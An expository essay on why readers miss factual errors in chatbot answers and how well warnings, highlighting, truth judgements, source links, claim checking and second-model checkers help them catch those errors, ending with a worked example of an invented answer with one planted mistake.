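Most chatbots already slow their answers down a little by displaying them bit by bit, and users seem to like this. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), which draws on a very large number of votes on AI answers, people were less likely to vote for an answer that appeared all at once than for one that appeared gradually. Among the gradual answers, those that finished later did no better, so the extra time did not explain the preference. Users were also less likely to ask another question after a longer wait.

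A vote records which answer someone preferred, and people can prefer an answer that contains a false date. Displaying an answer gradually might even make its errors more convincing if it makes the answer look more thoughtful. Requiring readers to click for each new paragraph would be worth testing, because each click would give them a natural moment to doubt what they had read. There seems to be no published experiment that counts the errors people catch this way.

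### Writing one's own answer first

Someone who writes down "Noah" before asking a chatbot about the Ark can compare its answer with their own. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a version of this idea with 398 people, who wrote a short essay on the four-day working week from summaries of four sources. One group wrote without AI, and another had a chatbot that would write text for them from the start. A third group could use only a tutoring chatbot until their draft contained a position and a supporting claim, after which the chatbot that wrote text became available.

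Everyone then worked without AI help to judge eight AI-generated passages about the same sources. Half the passages either misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

Participants recognised 49% of the flawed passages as flawed. People who first had to start their own draft judged the passages faster than those who had the full chatbot from the start, and they had the highest accuracy relative to time taken of any group. But they had spent longer on the essay and said it took more effort. Total time did not differ significantly between the groups, so the method moved work to an earlier stage without adding much.

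To test whether the delay alone was responsible, Su and colleagues recruited a fourth group. Each member was due to get the full chatbot on a schedule copied from someone in the third group. The people who had to write first judged the passages faster than the fourth group and were better at naming the type of error in passages they recognised as flawed. The two groups were about equally good at recognising flawed passages. The comparison is weaker because the fourth group joined later instead of being randomly assigned, and 34 of its 94 members never received the full chatbot before handing in their essays, 14 of them due to a software fault.

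The task also differs from ordinary reading in ways that matter for semantic illusions. Participants knew they were looking for flaws and had the sources in front of them, so they could catch an error by checking the sources instead of remembering the right fact. Writing an essay about working hours also takes much more work than most people will do before asking a simple factual question, such as when penicillin was discovered.

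Working alone first can backfire when time is short. According to Su and colleagues' summary of *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, people under time pressure thought more critically when they had the language model from the start, but early access could make people with enough time do worse. Forced delays might also frustrate people who want quick help with a routine task, according to that 2026 study.

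## Do warnings and checking aids help?

Few people will draft their own answer before asking a chatbot a quick question, and most chatbots only display a line of small print about possible mistakes. Erickson and Mattson also warned participants in their Moses experiments, who still missed about half the errors, so there is little reason to expect the small print to help much. A warning that specifies what kind of problem to look for, which small print rarely does, may work better, as one did when Baker told students to expect conflicts with what they knew.

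### A warning on every answer

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot-style warning on 419 people in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They had GPT-3.5 write a correct answer to each of 54 general questions, plus one with a minor hallucination and one with a major hallucination. For the colour of the Sun seen from space, the correct answer was white. The minor hallucination was "a pale violet hue", and the major one was neon green, described as a closely guarded secret of space agencies.

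Each participant rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half the participants, every answer came with a notice that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating of correct answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Rating of minor hallucinations | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Rating of major hallucinations | 2.56 | 2.30 |
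| Minor hallucinations recognised | 25% | 32% |
| Major hallucinations recognised | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers but did not measurably change ratings of correct ones, with a margin of error of about 0.1 points. So it seems to have made people slightly better at telling true from false, which most of the aids that Kamas and colleagues tested did not clearly do. The effect is small, between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation, and people who saw the warning still missed two-thirds of the minor hallucinations.

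The effect may be even smaller for a semantic illusion. The false answers were recognizable by their tone, with words such as "surprisingly" and mentions of secrets, so a warned reader could become wary of odd wording without recalling any fact. Two-thirds of the answers were false, and Nahar and colleagues didn't check what participants knew. According to their ethics statement, all participants learned that the texts were machine-generated and could include hallucinations. If they learned this before rating the answers, the experiment compared a repeated warning with a single one.

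Participants were also rating accuracy as they read, which people don't normally do. *Learning errors from fiction* (2006) tested warnings on students who were just reading stories. The warnings didn't reduce the number of story errors that students later gave as answers to general-knowledge questions. Simpler prose didn't either, though it should have left them more attention for checking. A warning may help only readers who are already judging what they read.

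### What people say they do

Small-print warnings that generative AI can make mistakes repeat what most people already know. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. In May 2025, 70% of respondents thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does.

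An open question about whether, why and how people check the results drew 890 usable answers. Of these respondents, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. About a quarter said they rarely or never check. Some of them trusted the system, some used it only for unimportant things, and some thought checking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

These habits are self-reported. Most people know they ought to check, so they may overstate how often they do, and "sometimes" could mean one answer in 20. Prajod and colleagues recorded participants' behaviour in their study of news labels and found that they looked up the source for fewer than half of the articles, even when a label mentioned AI.

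How people decide when to check is a bigger problem. In the survey, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they know. This catches obvious errors, such as a neon green Sun, but not semantic illusions, which don't look suspicious. Kelley and colleagues raise the same concern about errors that are hard to detect.

They also asked people to mark the phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. People liked advice to double-check the results and disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes, and Kelley and colleagues recommend against repeating vague warnings. That is sensible advice for writing notices people will tolerate, but people can like a notice without catching more errors because of it. The warning that Nahar and colleagues tested was vague, and participants saw it 18 times, yet it helped a little. This doesn't establish whether it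 would still help after a year of daily use.

### Why highlighting can backfire

Marking the phrases that readers need to check spares them the search that a general warning requires, but it can also strengthen the influence of errors. In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) used red print for some of these phrases, so readers only had to judge whether they were correct. Readers became more likely to repeat the errors on a later test, even when the errors contradicted well-known facts.

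In The Conversation, Fazio explains that readers paid more attention to the errors shown in red and so remembered them better. Slowing down an audio version of the stories had a similar effect. Paying extra attention to "Saturn is the largest planet" strengthens the reader's memory of that sentence, whether or not the reader recalls that Jupiter is the largest.

This seems to conflict with the experiments in which capital letters helped people catch Moses. But those participants had to answer or reject each question immediately, while the story readers could read a red phrase and move on. The studies also measured different things, so highlighting could both help people catch more errors while reading and make the ones they miss harder to forget.

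The red font also did not show readers which phrases were false. A chatbot could do better by highlighting the words to which its model gave the lowest probabilities. In the earlier invented example, a model gives Fleming a probability of 90% as the discoverer of penicillin and Pasteur 4%. A program that marks every name below 50% would mark Pasteur whenever the model picked him and leave Fleming unmarked, so the mark would be evidence of an error. But if the model has learned the wrong fact and gives Pasteur 95%, the program will not mark his name, and the reader may take that as a sign that the name is correct.

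### Making readers decide

If highlighting fails because readers look without judging, making them judge should help. Brashier and colleagues tested this in the four experiments of their 2020 paper on accuracy and repetition. Some participants first rated how interesting a list of statements was, and others rated how true each one was. Later, both groups judged a longer list that repeated some of the statements. In the second experiment, with 99 students, these were the shares of false statements they accepted:

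| Facts contradicted | First task | New statements | Repeated statements |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Well known | Rate interest | 46% | 56% |
| Well known | Rate truth | 46% | 43% |
| Obscure | Rate interest | 55% | 67% |
| Obscure | Rate truth | 51% | 56% |

After rating how interesting statements were, students showed the usual effect of repetition. Rating truth instead removed this effect for well-known facts but only reduced it for obscure ones. The difference between the two kinds of fact wasn't statistically reliable in this experiment, but it was in the third and fourth, which tested what each student knew. One would expect this difference if rating truth works by making people use knowledge they already have. In the fourth experiment, the benefit of rating truth lasted two days.

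Later work supports the main result. In two experiments with 575 people, Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, found a smaller repetition effect for news headlines when people had first rated the headlines' accuracy. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* suggests that people may store a "true" or "false" tag with each statement they judge. If so, someone who misses an error and rates the statement true could store the wrong tag.

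These experiments measured what people believed later, and a reader can avoid the repetition effect without catching many errors. The students who had rated truth still accepted 43% of the repeated statements that contradicted well-known facts. Fazio describes a more direct test, in which people read stories one sentence at a time and decided whether each sentence contained an error. They caught about 30% of the errors, although they knew enough to catch at least 70%. So they missed more than half of the errors they could have caught, even though their only task was to look for them.

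They were still less likely to pick up false information than ordinary readers. *Learning errors from fiction* likewise found that students repeated fewer errors if they pressed a key whenever they noticed one. Judging each statement also adds fairly little time. In the first experiment by Brashier and colleagues, rating a statement's truth took 5.6 seconds and rating its interest took 4.1, a difference of about two and a half minutes over 100 statements.

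### Source links and lists of claims

None of this helps if the reader never knew the correct fact. A source link can supply it, but only if the reader opens the link and reads enough to compare the source with the claim. In the survey, 25% of those who answered said they compared results with other sources. Oliveira and colleagues' study suggests that links can also reassure people who don't open them.

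Giving people the source doesn't guarantee that they will use it well either. Su and colleagues' participants missed about half of the flawed passages with the sources in front of them, although many of the flaws were unsupported conclusions, which are harder to check than a name or date.

Claim-by-claim checking divides an answer into short statements and compares each with a source. It may help both by supplying knowledge and by moving false details out of the background clauses where readers tend to miss them. Kelley and colleagues write that designs for helping people verify AI output often improve error detection, speed or how much people like the tool. One such design warns users and then helps them verify and audit the text. Zhang and colleagues' panel of supported claims also had a large effect on ratings, but the researchers had made sure that the panel was always right.

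The main drawback of checking claims is the time it takes. If 2% of claims are false and each check takes half a minute, a reader who checks everything will spend 25 minutes for each error found, even if no check misses an error. Suppose instead that the reader can pick out the fifth of the claims that contains half the errors. Among 100 claims, the reader would then make 20 checks and find one of the two errors in ten minutes. This saves 15 minutes per error found but leaves the other error in the text.

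### Can a second model do the checking?

Readers could save this time by asking another model to look for errors. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, tested how well GPT-5.4 finds factual errors in Japanese news articles without looking anything up. They planted the kinds of errors that the newspaper publisher Nikkei had printed and later corrected, such as wrong names, dates and units, and asked the model to mark the wrong words.

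Two numbers describe the result. Precision (*P*) is the share of marked words that were really wrong, and recall (*R*) is the share of wrong words that the model marked. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Most of GPT-5.4's marks were right (78.7% precision), but it missed about three in five of the wrong words (38.8% recall), which gives an F1 of 52%. It did best on errors that conflicted with the surrounding text and worse on those that took outside knowledge to spot. Newer models and models that can search the web may do better.

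Precision would probably be lower in ordinary text, because all but 100 of the 1,200 test articles had a planted error. If 100 articles contained one error each, the model would mark about 39 of the errors and make around ten false marks. If only ten of the articles contained an error and the number of false marks stayed the same, it would mark about four errors, and only 27% of its marks would be right.

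On 147 real errors that Nikkei had published and later corrected, the F1 score fell to 16.9%. The newspaper's staff had missed these errors, so the model may tend to miss the same errors that people do. But it is at least as likely that the score fell because many of the real errors concerned facts too obscure for most people or models to get right, such as the spelling of a manager's name.

Models may also have more trouble finding the kinds of errors that models make. GPT-5.4 did relatively well on wrong units and misplaced digits, such as a record body weight of 635 g instead of 635 kg. But Iwamoto and colleagues found almost no such errors when they examined 620 hallucinated answers from two other collections. In one collection, many answers swapped a name for another of the same type, such as one former Japanese prime minister for another. These close impostors fit the earlier prediction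 about how models go wrong.

Language models have also shown the Moses illusion. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of ChatGPT questions from Hannon and Daneman's study, including distorted ones such as a question that called Snoopy a cat. ChatGPT flagged 13% of the distorted questions when the wrong term was close in meaning to the right one and 17% when it was more distant. It flagged none of the undistorted questions. Hannon and Daneman's participants had caught between 53% and 68% of the distortions. The ChatGPT version dates from January 2023, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

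### Do the model and the reader miss the same errors?

A second checker is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose a reader catches 40% of errors and a model 39%. If their misses are unrelated, 60% × 61%, or about 37% of the errors, will get past both. But suppose half the errors are obvious and half are subtle. The reader catches 70% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, while the model catches 70% and 8%. Their overall rates are the same, but 46% of the errors get past both.

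People and models may miss some of the same errors. Like people, the early ChatGPT missed slightly more close impostors than distant ones, although the difference wasn't reliable when the best-known examples were excluded. But GPT-5.4 was best at catching errors that conflict with the surrounding text, and Cook's readers often missed an error of this kind, a cello that became a violin. A model might therefore be most useful for finding contradictions within a long answer. Overall scores can't show how much the misses overlap, so researchers would have to give people and a model the same errors and compare their misses item by item.

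Asking a model to check its own answer is riskier. If it wrote "Pasteur" because it had learned the wrong fact, it will probably accept the name when it rereads the sentence.

The reader may also rely on the model and stop looking. If the model marks a share *r* of the errors, the reader accepts every correct mark, and the reader catches a share *u* of the unmarked errors, then:

share caught = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

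If a tool marks 39% of the errors and the reader still catches 40% of the unmarked ones, the reader ends up with 63% of all errors. If the reader relaxes and catches only 10% of the unmarked errors, the total falls to 45%, slightly more than the 40% they would have caught alone. With a tool that marks only 10% of the errors, the reader does worse than with no tool once they catch less than 33% of the unmarked ones. A fair test of any marking tool therefore has to include errors that the tool leaves unmarked and a group of readers who don't have the tool.

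### Comparing the aids

| Aid | What it changes | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Sensitivity, slightly | Nahar and colleagues: 32% of minor hallucinations recognised, against 25% | Almost none, though people dislike it |
| Highlighting without a verdict | Mostly response bias | Kamas and colleagues: more hits and more false alarms. Eslick and colleagues: errors repeated more often later | Doubts about correct words, better memory for missed errors |
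| Judging truth while reading | Use of facts the reader knows | Brashier and colleagues: no repetition effect for known facts | A second or two per statement |
| Source links | Knowledge available, if the reader opens them | Su and colleagues: 49% of flawed passages recognised with sources at hand | Reading time, false reassurance |
| Claim-by-claim checking | Knowledge available | Partly inferred from studies of sentence structure | About 25 minutes per error if 2% of claims are false |
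| Second model without sources | Knowledge available | Iwamoto and colleagues: 39% of planted errors found | False marks, complacency |

The first three aids can only help readers use what they know, while the others can tell them something new. A reader usually can't tell which kind of help a given detail needs, so it makes sense to try memory first and look up the rest:

1. Choose the details that would matter if they were wrong.
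2. Include names and dates in background clauses, such as those that begin with "after" or "who".
3. Turn each detail into a question that leaves it out, and answer from memory before looking back.
4. Look up anything that memory can't supply or that is too important to trust to memory. Use a source that the chatbot didn't write, and make sure it supports the claim as well as mentioning the same names.
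5. Ask a second model if there is time, but don't treat a lack of objections as confirmation.

The third step matters most for semantic illusions. The older adults in Umanath, Dolan and Marsh's study often missed a wrong name in a question but could supply the right one when asked directly. But each step is based on separate experiments, so it is hard to say how well the steps would work together.

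Here is an invented chatbot answer with one false detail:

> The Panama Canal opened in 1914 and spares ships the long voyage around South America. Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had built the Suez Canal, led a French attempt that began in 1881 and collapsed in 1889. After Franklin Roosevelt supported Panama's break from Colombia in 1903, the United States took over the project and finished it in ten years. Panama gained full control of the canal at the end of 1999.

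Suppose a teacher wants to use this passage in a lesson on how the United States came to build the canal. The most important details are the president, the date, the country Panama broke away from and the American takeover. The president's name is easy to miss because it is in an "after" clause, and the surname is right.

"Who was president of the United States in 1903?" is a better question than "Why did Franklin Roosevelt support Panama?" because it leaves out the name and so doesn't take the error for granted. A teacher who knows the answer will think of Theodore Roosevelt and notice the mismatch. One who doesn't can find it in a list of presidents in half a minute, whereas a search for "Roosevelt Panama Canal" will bring up many pages that seem to support the chatbot's claim.

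The teacher has now checked four of about a dozen details. If the false one had been the year the French attempt collapsed, it would have ended up in the lesson.
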